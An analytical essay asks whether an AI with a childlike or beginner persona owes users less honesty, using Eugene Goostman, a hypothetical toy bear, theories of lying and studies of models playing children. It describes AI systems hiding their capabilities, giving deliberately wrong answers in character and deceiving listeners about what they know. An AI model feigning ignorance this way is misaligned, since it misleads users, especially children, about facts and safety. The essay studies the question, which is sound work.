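# Does an AI that presents itself as a child, a pet or a beginner owe its users less honesty?

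## What a limited-competence persona is, and what honesty asks of an AI

Companies often give an AI system a persona, meaning a name, a character and a manner of speaking. A limited-competence persona presents the system as knowing or understanding little, because the character is a small child, a pet, a cartoon creature or a beginner. The best-known early case is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot (a program that converses in text) that three programmers began building in Saint Petersburg in 2001. They presented it as a thirteen-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, who kept a guinea pig and wrote imperfect English, because they hoped people would forgive a foreign boy's mistakes.

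Eugene competed in versions of the Turing test, in which judges exchange typed messages with hidden partners and try to tell the machines from the humans. In June 2012, at Bletchley Park in England, it won first prize against four other programs. *Chatbot Eugene put to Turing test wins first prize* (Owano, 2012) reported that it fooled the judges 29% of the time. Two years later, at the Royal Society in London, thirty judges each had five minutes to chat with Eugene and a human side by side. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) reported that Eugene convinced 33% of them. The organisers' later paper, *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015), shows that only six judges, or one in five, answered "human". Another four were unsure, and the paper included them because it counted as a success every judge who did not mark Eugene as a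 machine.

It is hard to say how much of this Eugene owed to the persona. Vladimir Veselov, one of the programmers, explained in the University of Reading's announcement that Eugene could claim to know anything, while the boy's age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), wrote that earlier contest entrants had also given their programs characters with built-in excuses. He retold a parody by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy had offered an electric typewriter that just sat and hummed as a faultless simulation of a patient with "infantile autism". The parody illustrates that the less competence a character claims, the less any answer or silence can count against the program.

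In the 2014 transcripts, though, the boy's age seldom came up. Eugene stated it in one of the ten chats that Warwick and Shah printed. Of the six judges who answered "human", four thought they had talked to a non-native speaker of English and only two to a teenager. Warwick and Shah give more credit to habits such as answering a question with a question and adding an occasional spelling error. Shah, Warwick and colleagues reproduce a clearer example of the excuse, from the 2012 contest, in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*. A judge asked a program what it did for a living. It replied that it was only 13 and still at school, and the judge marked it as human.

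Those judges knew that they were playing a game and that some of their partners were machines trying to pass as people. Even so, Bennie Mols, a science writer who judged in 2014, wondered in Communications of the ACM whether a chatbot should be allowed to pretend to be thirteen. This is a question about fair play in a contest, but it becomes one about honesty when people ask a system questions because they want the answers.

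### How companies make personas, and who decides what

Eugene's programmers built the character largely from stock replies and rules for choosing among them. Today a company can create a character with a paragraph of instructions, because large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, have learned from large amounts of text and can write in almost any voice. The company puts the instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message and which the user normally never sees. For example, the company might write that the model is a small animal that uses short sentences and is confused by long words.

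A prompt of this kind can help a model pass as human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona and ran five-minute tests in which each judge talked to the model and a person at once. The judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real human. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same prompt, reached 56%. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) links Eugene to the prompts in earlier online tests of GPT-4 because both may have influenced judges in similar ways.

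Prompting is the cheapest way to create such a persona, but a company can also train a model further on sample conversations in character, so that the character holds up without being described each time. It can add a synthetic voice with the pitch and pauses of a child's speech. It can also put a microphone and a loudspeaker inside a plush toy, send the user's words to a model on a distant server and play back the reply. The voice and the fur make the AI seem small and harmless from the start, even to users too young to read a notice on the box.

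A limited-competence persona need not remove any of the model's knowledge. A model prompted to talk like a toddler still has whatever it learned about spiders and medicines, and under a different prompt it can answer questions about them in detail.

Three parties shape how a persona behaves. The model developer trains the model and sets its outer limits. The deployer offers the system to users and chooses its persona; OpenAI calls this party the "developer" and Anthropic calls it the "operator". The user steers the conversation, and may ask for a game or a story. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Under it, OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).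 *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) lists honesty, factuality and personality among the default behaviours that the Spec covers. A deployer who wants a childish character therefore starts from defaults that another company chose, unless the deployer also developed the model.

The division matters when a character tells a user something false. The fault lies with the deployer if the system prompt asked for charming mistakes, and with the company that trained the model if the model would get that fact wrong in any character.

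### The toy bear

In an invented example used from here on, a company sells a toy bear that says it is four years old, and a capable language model writes its replies. Real toys of this sort exist. A user asks the bear how many legs a spider has, whether the bear is alive, and whether it is safe to take two of grandma's pills.

The harm a wrong answer can do depends on the question. If the bear says that a spider has six legs, it does little harm, and some buyers would find it sweet. "Yes, I'm alive" may be part of a game or an answer to a child who sincerely wants to know. A cheerful "yes" about the pills could put somebody in hospital. The user matters too, since an adult who bought the bear as a joke and a five-year-old alone with it will understand the same words differently.

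### Real limits and feigned limits

In June 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Eugene something close to the spider question, how many legs an ant has. He reports the exchange in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*. Eugene answered "Something between 2 and 4" and "Maybe, three?", the same reply it had given about a camel. Aaronson protested that he knew at thirteen how many legs a camel has.

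Eugene's ignorance was a real limit, meaning a limit of the underlying system. The program picked up keywords and fell back on canned or evasive lines, so it couldn't have given a better answer about ants by playing a different character. Some of its other failings were feigned limits, which belong only to the persona. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) cites Eugene's typing mistakes in a discussion of deliberate errors, which designers add to make a program's larger gaps in intelligence less noticeable.

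So Eugene's persona gave a false reason for the program's real limitations. A judge who thought "he's only thirteen, he won't know much" had the wrong explanation but roughly the right expectation. A user who expects little of the toy bear, however, has a false belief about what the system could have told them, because its model can count a spider's legs.

The bear also has real limits. Language models still make things up, and a model that has never seen grandma's pill bottle cannot know what is in it. When the bear says "I don't know", the user cannot tell whether the model lacks the answer or only the character does.

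### "I know little", "this is pretend" and "this may be wrong"

"I'm only four" can carry at least three messages, though people who defend or attack such personas often treat it as carrying only one.

Saying "I know little" gives the listener a reason for discounting, which means believing a statement less because of who or what made it. It does not suggest that the speaker is joking. A real four-year-old who says that spiders have six legs is sincere but mistaken.

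A company notice with the message "This is pretend" is a fiction label, meaning that what the system says is made up. Users who accept the label have no information to discount, because nobody has offered any. "This may be wrong" is a disclaimer, often found in small print under a chatbot's text box. It means that the system's statements are real attempts to inform, but that they may fail. An assistant that sounds like an expert can carry the same disclaimer.

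In the pills example, a user who hears "I know little" should ask somebody else, and one who hears "this is pretend" should conclude that the bear gave no advice. "This may be wrong" implies that the bear did give advice and that the user ought to check it. That message is true of every model now on sale, but "I know little" is false when it comes from a bear that runs on a capable model, at least if "I" refers to the model.

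### Honesty, truthfulness and pretending

Everyday speech uses "honest" and "truthful" almost interchangeably. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate them. An honest system avoids asserting anything that it does not believe. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes. For every statement S, in their notation:

- Honest: states(S) ⟹ believes(S)
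- Truthful: states(S) ⟹ is_true(S)

Suppose the bear's model learned from a bad source that grandma's pills are harmless sweets, and the bear repeats this. The bear has been honest but untruthful. If it says that a spider has six legs when its model represents the number as eight, it has been neither honest nor truthful, provided it was making a real assertion.

People disagree about whether a language model believes anything, and Evans and colleagues take no firm position. They expect a good method to ascribe beliefs that predict what a system does where it acts competently, and that correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. The first condition is easy to apply to the bear. If the model answers "eight" in every role except this one, "eight" is the better candidate for what it believes.

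If a rule required only honesty, a company that wanted a bear with endearing errors could deliberately train a model to believe those errors instead of having it pretend to, and the bear would be honest when it stated them. Evans and colleagues call the general problem "strategic delusion", and it is part of why they prefer to aim at truthfulness. Since no system is right every time, they propose that AI systems avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Whether a statement is negligent depends on the information the system had, how well AI of the day understands the topic and the standards of the field, regardless of why the system made the statement.

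Their standard rarely requires a system to volunteer information and lets it stay silent, so a persona has more room than it may seem to. A bear that answers the question about the pills with "let's ask a grown-up" says nothing false and stays in character. "I don't know how many legs a spider has" is more awkward, because it is a claim about what the speaker knows, and it is false of the model even though it is true of the four-year-old.

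All this applies to assertions, but much of what a toy says is not an assertion. A sincere claim is a statement offered as true of the real world. If the user says "no, really, I need it for school" and the bear answers "eight", that is a sincere claim. A performative claim is a statement that both sides understand as part of a story, game or role. If the bear says during a pirate adventure that there is treasure under the sofa, it has not lied, even if there is no treasure. (Philosophers of language also use "performative" for utterances that do the thing they name, such as promises, but that is a separate use of the word.)

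The definition is hard to apply because it requires that "both sides understand". Whether a claim is performative therefore depends on the listener as well as the speaker, so a deployer cannot settle the matter alone by writing a playful character. The bear's "I'm alive" is performative when the listener is an adult enjoying the joke, but not when a small child is trying to work out whether the bear feels pain and takes the sentence as an answer.

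### Three positions

Most positions on what the bear owes its user fall into three groups. On the lowering view, a clearly declared persona reduces the duty to be truthful, so a bear that has told everyone it is four owes them less accuracy than an assistant that presents itself as an expert. On the full-duty view, the duty depends on what the system can do and what listeners come to believe, and the persona does not change it. On the minimum-duty view, the bear may say false things within its role, but some claims, such as an answer about the pills, must always be true.

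## The view that a declared persona lowers the duty to be truthful

The view that a declared persona lowers the duty to be truthful rests on the idea that speakers owe people the truth to the extent that they have led them to expect it. Its defenders can draw on philosophical theories of human speech, most of which were developed without AI in mind.

### Why an actor who speaks a false line does not lie

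An actor who says "I am dying" on stage knows the statement is false, but nobody calls the actor a liar. Under the traditional definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets it out, to lie is to make a statement that one believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it. The actor doesn't intend the audience to believe the line. An actor could still lie from the stage by speaking the line to make the audience think the actor really had a fatal illness.

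The philosopher Thomas Carson looks to the context instead. On Carson's first definition, a person lies by meeting four conditions:

- The person makes a false statement.
- The person believes that it is false or probably false, or at least does not believe that it is true.
- The context is one in which making the statement warrants its truth.
- The person does not think that this warranty is missing.

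To warrant a statement is to promise or guarantee, openly or by implication, that it is true. Carson's example of speech without a warranty is a negotiation between two hardened bargainers. Each says "that is the highest I can go", each knows that the other routinely misstates such things, and neither objects. Carson concludes that neither lies, because on his account a liar invites people to rely on a statement and betrays them, and neither bargainer invites the other to rely on what he says.

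Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treats truthfulness as one of the rules that make conversation work. It lists two maxims of Quality, "Do not say what you believe to be false" and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." A speaker can opt out of a maxim by making it plain that he or she won't cooperate in the way it requires. Grice's example is a speaker who says "my lips are sealed" and then stops informing. The bear's company appears to opt out of Quality while the bear keeps talking. It is much less clear how anyone could do that, because Grice thought the other maxims might operate only if listeners can take the first maxim of Quality for granted.

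Grice's list also includes flouting, which fits the toy bear better. A speaker flouts a maxim by breaking it so blatantly that the listener looks for some other point in the remark. When the bear says "I'm four" to the adult who has just put in its batteries, the adult can work out that the remark is an invitation to play.

Grice also made a passing remark that helps the lowering view. He said that if a stranger joins you in tinkering with your broken-down car, you come to expect real help, unless there are signs that the stranger is "merely an incompetent meddler". A persona of limited competence can be such a sign.

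### From "no warranty" to "no lie"

Put together, these ideas give an argument in five steps:

1. A speaker lies only by warranting a statement that the speaker does not believe.
2. A speaker can withdraw the warranty by making the context plain, as actors do.
3. A company that clearly declares a limited-competence persona withdraws the warranty from what the character says.
4. So a falsehood told in character is not a lie.
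5. The duty to be truthful is a duty not to betray the trust that a warranty invites, so a company that has withdrawn the warranty owes less truth.

Carson and the others were defining lying, so the first four steps concern only the meaning of that word and do not settle what people owe one another. The fifth step does that, and it is the one an opponent is most likely to reject.

A milder version of the third step holds that the persona weakens the warranty without removing it. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) study sentences such as "Jane left the party, I think", where the hedge "I think" weakens the speaker's commitment by conveying that the speaker doesn't know whether Jane left. They suggest that the stronger a grasp of the matter speakers present themselves as having, the more responsible they are for the claim. Van Elswyk, in *Hedged testimony*, adds that a hedge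 also changes what the listener is entitled to believe on the speaker's word. A defender can therefore treat "I'm only four" as a standing hedge, as though the bear ended every sentence with "I think, but I'm little". Unlike the pretence version, on which the warranty disappears altogether, this version doesn't require anyone to treat the conversation as a story.

### The fiction caveat in "Truthful AI"

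Evans and colleagues support the pretence version, even though they want AI systems to meet a higher standard of truthfulness than people do. They consider the objection that their standard would ban useful falsehoods, and reply by asking whether a falsehood is still useful when the audience knows it is false. Fiction is, and so are many of the simplified explanations that adults give children, which are strictly false. In these cases the system can first give a caveat, for instance by announcing that it is about to tell a story. They hold that the sentences that follow, which would be false on their own, are not false in the context of the caveat.

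Evans and colleagues hold a storytelling machine to the same standard of truthfulness as any other. The caveat that it is telling stories changes what it is claiming, but it must still be truthful about whatever it claims. They reach the same result as the view that a persona lowers the duty to be truthful, but for a different reason.

They add the condition, in a footnote, that the scope of a caveat must match what the audience will expect on hearing it. A system that says it is telling a story typically may not use that announcement to excuse a falsehood a week later, when a listener would naturally think the story had ended.

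Other falsehoods, such as a kind word about a bad haircut, help only if the listener doesn't notice them, so a caveat would spoil the effect. Evans and colleagues suggest that a system can often decline to answer, and that society might allow a few tightly controlled exceptions. If it does, they would ask for "meta-truthfulness", meaning the system tells the truth about the broad circumstances in which it might say something false. A bear that met this requirement could pretend to be four, but if a parent asked whether it ever says untrue things, it would have to say accurately when it does.

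Supporters of this view take the idea from *Meta-Honesty*, in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) proposed a code for people. The code asks them to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and to tell anyone who asks, frankly, when they would lie. Yudkowsky warned in capital letters against keeping only the second part, and wrote that the code is "not an escape hatch". A listener who knows a speaker's policy can still be fooled, because people do not keep every possibility in mind. Yudkowsky therefore judges any lie by whether one would defend it to somebody who had never heard of the code. A toy company could easily defend a joke about spiders to such a person, but it would struggle to defend a false answer about medicine by pointing to a page that explains how the character works.

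### Chatbots as make-believe

Some philosophers hold that people who chat with a machine are already playing a game of make-believe, with or without a caveat. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) tries to explain how people learn things from a chatbot's text even though, on most theories of meaning, the text is meaningless because the machine doesn't intend to communicate anything. Mallory draws on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is an object that determines what players are to imagine, as a carpet does when children pretend that the floor is lava. On this account, the chatbot's text is a prop for imagining a character who is talking.

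Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, which played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but when she tried it she soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought the program had induced delusional thinking. Mallory finds it more plausible that she was like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death. If she had taken the program for an intelligent being, she might have worried about switching it off at night. *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (Krueger and Roberts, 2024) likewise describes users as pretending that an artificial agent has a life of its own.

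Users sometimes describe themselves as knowingly taking part in a fiction. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) quotes a woman who compared her relationship with a chatbot to reading romance novels, which people enjoy even though they know the stories aren't true.

If all talk with chatbots is make-believe, a defender of the lowering view might say that the bear's company never gave a warranty that what the bear says is true. But that argument would excuse a serious medical AI assistant just as fully, so the persona would make no difference.

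Mallory's theory doesn't lead to that view, because people play some games of make-believe to find things out. Saying that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot invites the listener to imagine a boot, but the purpose is to locate a real town. Similarly, somebody who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso goes along with the fiction that Siri is speaking, then uses the answer in real life. Mallory compares this to using a pocket calculator, which doesn't literally answer questions either. A calculator that gave charming but wrong answers would be useless in that game. A question about grandma's pills is much more like a sum than like the lava on the carpet, so the lowering view holds only if the user is playing for the sake of the story.

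Fictionalism also has critics. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) rejects it as a solution to the puzzle and proposes that chatbots make "proto-assertions", a category based on how assertion first develops. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded. Voinea and colleagues accept that chatbots are fictional characters but call them "leaky" fiction. A novel has chapter headings and a video game has loading screens, while a chatbot often appears in a window that looks just like the one people use to write to their friends. It remembers earlier conversations and can comment on events in the user's own life. All this makes it harder for users to remember that they are playing, and Voinea and colleagues think that companies design chatbots this way for commercial reasons.

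### What the permission is good for

Play offers the clearest practical case for the view that a declared persona lowers the duty to be truthful. An AI playing a bear would be a poor companion if it had to correct itself after every pirate story. A child may enjoy correcting the bear when it miscounts, and an adult learning Spanish may speak more freely to a character who also gets words wrong. A rule that treated each of these mistakes as a breach of honesty would remove the reason for having the character.

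Lower expectations can also protect people from a weak system. If the model behind a toy bear is small and often wrong, a beginner's manner invites less reliance than a professor's would. Evans and colleagues similarly concede that their proposed rule, by making AI more trustworthy, could lead to rarer but larger accidents, because people are less likely to stake much on unchecked answers from machines they distrust. They still expect the total harm to fall, and they recommend extra checks where the stakes are high. Their reply is persuasive for assistants that people consult for information. It is less persuasive for a cheap toy that nobody bought for its knowledge, provided that people discount what a childlike voice tells them.

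### What "I'm only four" leaves open

"Once upon a time" marks roughly where the pretending starts and "the end" marks where it stops, but "I'm only four" marks neither point. In a single afternoon, the bear might say in the same voice that there is treasure under the sofa, that it is raining, that spiders have six legs and that it is nearly bedtime. The child is meant to act on the statements about rain and bedtime. By the standard in the footnote of Evans and colleagues, a caveat that the bear gave when it came out of the box cannot cover all of these statements for the life of the toy.

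A company could deal with this by having the bear say "let's pretend" before a game and use a plainer voice for real information. Experiments would be needed to find out whether young users understand such signals. If they do, they would be relying on the signals to know when the bear is pretending, and not on the persona, as the argument assumes.

The declaration is also a claim, and its effect depends on whether the listener believes it. An adult who knows that the bear is not four can treat the remark as the start of a game, as the pretence version requires. Only the hedging version can apply to a five-year-old who believes it, and a hedge can mislead too. Benton and van Elswyk point out that it is odd to say "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did." The bear's standing hedge is similarly odd if its model can reliably state how many legs a spider has.

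Even a proper hedge would excuse less than this view needs. A hedge relaxes only one of Grice's two maxims of Quality, the one that requires adequate evidence. Someone who says "six, I think" may have weak grounds, but is still supposed to believe the answer is six. When the bear says "six, I think" and its model represents the number as eight, "I think" adds a second falsehood. The hedging version of the view therefore suits weak systems such as Eugene Goostman, whose ignorance was real, but fails for systems that feign their limits.

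A defender may answer that "I" refers to the character rather than the model. But this is the pretence version of the view again, and it assumes that the listener can tell the character from the machine.

Carson objected to a rival definition of lying because, under it, a notoriously dishonest person could not lie to people who distrust him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Carson's own definition has the same result. Applied to toys, it would mean that a company's bears could lie less as they became less reliable and people came to know it. Under Carson's fourth condition, a company that sincerely thinks everybody takes the bear's talk as play also tells no lie, even to a child who takes every word as a guarantee.

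The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius would have excused the bear more completely still. Grotius defined a lie as a violation of the listener's right to judge freely, and held that children lack this right, so that nobody can lie to them. Critics call such definitions morally lax, and a toy company that relied on this one would be claiming a licence to say anything to its youngest customers. (An adult buyer who has agreed to the bear's mistakes raises a separate argument, from consent.)

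It is also unclear who gives the warranty. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) discuss how AI systems can produce "proxy assertions", made on behalf of a person. If the bear speaks for the company in this way, then the company gives the guarantee and has to be the one to withdraw it. A line spoken in character is a strange way to do that. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, objects that users cannot make sense of these conversations without holding the chatbot itself to what it has said. In that case, many users would not connect a notice from the company with the promises they hear from the bear.

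Finally, people can deceive without lying. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as intentionally causing false beliefs. Someone who wears a police uniform without being a police officer makes no statement and so tells no lie, but may well deceive. A small voice and a plush body can deceive in the same way. The five-step argument would then show that the company had not lied, but not whether it had misled anyone, so the fifth step needs a separate defence.

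### The bear's three answers

The view that a declared persona lowers the duty to be truthful is most convincing in a case like that of an AI playing a bear who says a spider has six legs. If the user understands that the bear's wrong answers are part of the character, the AI is not presenting "six" as true and does not have to correct it. Once the user asks again in earnest, the AI may no longer give a wrong answer in character.

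On the pretence version of this view, an AI persona's "Yes, I'm alive" is acceptable for the same reason as a puppet's remark about its breakfast, which is that the listener knows it is pretence. That reason doesn't apply when a small child asks sincerely. A defender who still wants to allow the answer has to say that declaring the persona is enough, whether or not the listener understands the declaration. The defender can then no longer rely on the comparison with actors and bargainers, whose listeners know what is going on.

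The pills are the hardest case. Taken literally, the five steps imply that a cheerful "yes" is not a lie, because the bear had already declared that it was four. Most defenders would want to avoid this conclusion. They can say that nobody asks about medicine as part of a game, so the question restores the warranty. Or they can say that the answer is wrong because it is dangerous, whether or not it is dishonest. Voinea and colleagues offer a basis for the second reply, since they hold companies responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and prevented, even when a fictional character is speaking. On either reply, the declared persona no longer determines what the bear may say about the pills.

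## The view that the duty follows what the system can do and what listeners believe

On the full-duty view, what the toy bear may say about grandma's pills depends on what a system like it could have got right and what its listeners end up believing. Its small voice and its claim to be four matter only if they change one of these.

Evans and colleagues give the most detailed account of how the duty follows what the system can do. Their exception for fiction supports the opposing view, but their test for negligent falsehoods makes no exception for a system that seems weak.

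### How the negligence test works

The test's evaluators could be a small group of experts, a decentralised group like the editors of Wikipedia, or other AI systems. They first work out what a statement claims. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" refers to height and false if it refers to volume. Evans and colleagues would weight each reading by how likely listeners are to understand the sentence that way, because they want the rule to protect listeners from deception.

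On this view, how listeners interpret the bear's words determines much of what the persona determines on the opposing view. If nearly everyone who hears the bear say "six" takes it as a joke, the bear has hardly made a claim about spiders. But if most of its listeners are small children who want to know the answer, the literal reading gets nearly all the weight, whatever the company intended.

The evaluators then decide whether the claim is unacceptably likely to be false. They may use everything known about the matter, including facts discovered after the system spoke. The acceptable amount of doubt varies with the context and how sure the system sounded. A claim that is more likely true than not can still fail if the system stated it with far more confidence than was justified.

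The last step is to ask whether the AI system could have recognised the problem at the time. Evans and colleagues hold a system responsible for knowing anything it could easily have looked up, and probably also anything its developer or owner should have given it. Evaluators could judge whether the topic was too hard for current AI by looking at what other systems with similar purposes say in the same situation. For example, an AI hat seller might claim that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one part of it (UVB). The claim is negligent if almost all other AI sellers would have said something clearly more accurate, or "I don't know".

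Evaluators could also score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1 and have a benchmark group of AI systems do the same. The statement would be negligent if both scores fell below a set threshold, such as 0.2. "Spiders have six legs" might get 0 from the evaluators and 0.01 from the benchmark systems, so it would be negligent. A false claim about a spider that biologists reclassified last week might get 0.05 from the evaluators and 0.7 from the benchmark systems. It would not be negligent, because no current system could be expected to know it was false.

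If the bear guesses that two pills are safe and they turn out to be vitamins, it has not stated a falsehood, so it can apparently meet the standard. But Evans and colleagues also propose rating whole systems by how often they state negligent falsehoods and how bad the worst ones are. A bear that called every bottle in the bathroom safe would do badly on both measures.

### Why a weak system gets no easier test

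Evans and colleagues compare a system with other systems so that the result does not depend on how capable or careful that system was. If it did, they argue, unscrupulous companies would have a reason to deploy "(seemingly) weak systems".

Suppose two companies sell talking toy bears. One pays for a good model and checks its answers. The other saves money with a poor model, or buys the same good model and instructs it to act like a four-year-old. If each bear had to be only as accurate as it seemed able to be, the second company's bear could tell users falsehoods that would get the first company into trouble. The first company would spend more and be held to a stricter rule, so it would have good reason to make its own bear sound younger.

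The word "seemingly" matters because outsiders hear the same "six" whether the limit is real or feigned. A rule that excused real limits would therefore tend to excuse feigned ones too.

This may look harsh on somebody who builds a small model in good faith. The model can still decline to answer or say how unsure it is, but that helps only partly, because estimating uncertainty is also an ability that poor models tend to lack. The standard would also rise as evaluators updated the comparison systems, so an old toy bear could become negligent even though its answers hadn't changed.

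Choosing the comparison group is a bigger difficulty. If evaluators compare the bear only with other childlike toys, and all of them say "six" because customers find it sweet, then the bear passes. Evans and colleagues foresee cases in which every system in a field has the same incentive to say false things. They suggest that evaluators could then build their own comparison system, but admit that it would be hard to balance truthfulness against the field's main task. For toys the main task is play, so much of the disagreement about personas could become a disagreement about comparison groups. A defender of the full-duty view must compare the bear with capable systems that have no childish role.

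Evans and colleagues do allow standards to differ by use, so that legal information might need a higher standard than television recommendations. On these grounds, a toy could be held to a lower standard because little depends on most of what toys say. The same would be true of a toy that plays a professor. Neither toy would be held to a lower standard when answering a question about medicine.

### What the wrong amount of trust costs

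The negligence test concerns false statements. But listeners can also go wrong about a true statement, by misjudging who or what made it.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that two of grandma's pills would be dangerous, and the bear then says that they would be. How far the user's belief should rise depends on the bear's accuracy, *r*. If the bear is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, Bayes' rule gives:

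new belief = (0.3 × *r*) / (0.3 × *r* + 0.7 × (1 − *r*))

This is easier to see with 1,000 questions like this one, where the claim of danger is true in 300 and false in 700.

| Accuracy | Says "dangerous" and is right | Says "dangerous" and is wrong | Belief after hearing "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 285 | 35 | 285 of 320, or 89% |
| 60% | 180 | 280 | 180 of 460, or 39% |
| 50% | 150 | 350 | 150 of 500, or 30% |

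If the bear is right 95% of the time but the user thinks it is right only 60% of the time, its warning raises the user's estimate of the danger from 30% to 39%, when the evidence supports 89%. Somebody who hides pills only when danger seems more likely than not would leave these pills out, even though the warning was very probably correct. A user who treats everything the bear says as pretence gives the warning no more weight than a coin toss and stays at 30%.

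The opposite mistake is just as large. A careless system that is right 60% of the time but sounds like a pharmacist can leave the user 89% confident when the evidence supports only 39%. People who worry about AI and honesty usually have this mistake in mind. A persona of limited competence makes it less likely, which counts in the persona's favour, but it also makes the other mistake more likely if the model is good.

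### Robots that hide what they can do

The user who stops at 39% has a false belief about the bear, and the company encouraged it. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), John Danaher calls this sort of concealment "hidden state deception" and considers it the most troubling kind of robotic deception. The robot uses a signal to obscure a capacity or internal state that it has. In "superficial state deception", a robot signals a capacity that it lacks, and in "external state deception", it misrepresents the world outside itself. The bear can do all three. It hides an ability when it says "I'm only four", claims a state it lacks when it says "I'm alive", and misstates a fact about spiders when it says "six".

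Danaher's main example, from the law scholar Margot Kaminski and colleagues, is a social robot that turns its eyes away, as a polite person might, while a hidden camera keeps recording. Danaher calls this betrayal when the robot is a companion. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who separates "thin" relations, such as a purchase, from "thick" ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. Danaher argues that companies that sell robots as friends cannot avoid a friend's duties by pointing out that the friend is a machine.

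He objects far less to robots that seem to have feelings. He argues that outward behaviour is the best evidence we have of anyone else's inner life, so a robot that consistently acts as if it cares is not deceiving people merely by being a robot. Painting eyes on it, however, is not enough to show that it sees. On this account, it could be worse for the bear to say "I'm only four" than "I like you", though most parents would probably disagree.

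Leong and Selinger, in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), classify both kinds of pretence as "dishonest anthropomorphism", the misleading use of humanlike features. They stress that people respond to such features automatically, and they want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from people. Danaher thinks this single category blurs an important difference, because a robot can hide an ability without faking one. He also reports a reply from Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who argue that humanlike cues trigger emotional reactions that don't depend on false beliefs. That seems right about growing fond of a bear, but it is less convincing about "it's only little, it won't know", which is a belief about what the bear can do.

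It would still be a stretch to call the bear a traitor for hiding what it knows about spiders. The robot with the camera uses its hidden ability against its owner, and Danaher allows that concealment may be acceptable when it serves a good enough purpose, which a child's amusement might be. The case for betrayal is stronger if the bear records what it hears. Real four-year-olds forget most of what people tell them and have few people to repeat it to, but a toy with a microphone and a remote server may keep every word. If a child tells the bear a secret because it seems young, the persona has led the child to misjudge an ability that matters.

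### How models answer when they play a child

The accuracy in the table refers to what the system says in character. If the childish character gets 40% of its answers wrong, a user who stops at 39% has judged the bear correctly and has missed only the better answer that the same model could have given. If the character talks like a toddler but gives accurate answers, the persona has misled the user. So it matters how accurately models answer when they play someone who knows little.

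In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to describe 196 types of car as if it were 2, 4, 7, 13 or 20 years old. They removed the cars' names and had an image-recognition model use the descriptions to sort photographs. It sorted about 4% correctly with the 2-year-old's descriptions and 54.9% with the 20-year-old's. In a game, a smaller model chose repeatedly between two options with different payoffs, and it earned less when it impersonated a 2- or 4-year-old than when it impersonated a 13- or 20-year-old.

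These personas changed more than the vocabulary. But a two-year-old character who talks about the noise a car makes hasn't said anything false, even if this doesn't help to identify the car. Leaving out information in this way is close to silence, which Evans and colleagues permit.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, came closer to testing wrong answers. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations. In one task, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child must say where Maxi will look for it. Real three-year-olds often say the drawer, while most children of four and a half know that Maxi will try the cupboard. The simulated children also did better as their stated age rose, and GPT-4 generally followed real development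 more closely than GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 did too well for a child in some conditions, notably when the prompt included a stretch of real children's talk and did not mention an age.

The word "downplay" in that title suggests a model that knows the answer and hides it. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) calls the title a "semantic shortcut" and instead describes models as able to simulate entities with various abilities. On that description, there may be no single level of ability for a persona to conceal. The negligence test avoids this problem because evaluators compare the bear's answer with other systems' answers and don't have to decide what its model knows. Danaher's account does require the robot to have the ability, but it seems to be enough that the same toy would give the answer under another prompt.

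More recent work on simulated pupils, which teachers can practise on, suggests that models have trouble imitating ignorance. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "competence paradox" in which a model told to act as a novice cannot "unknow" the methods it has learned, and they continue to shape its answers.

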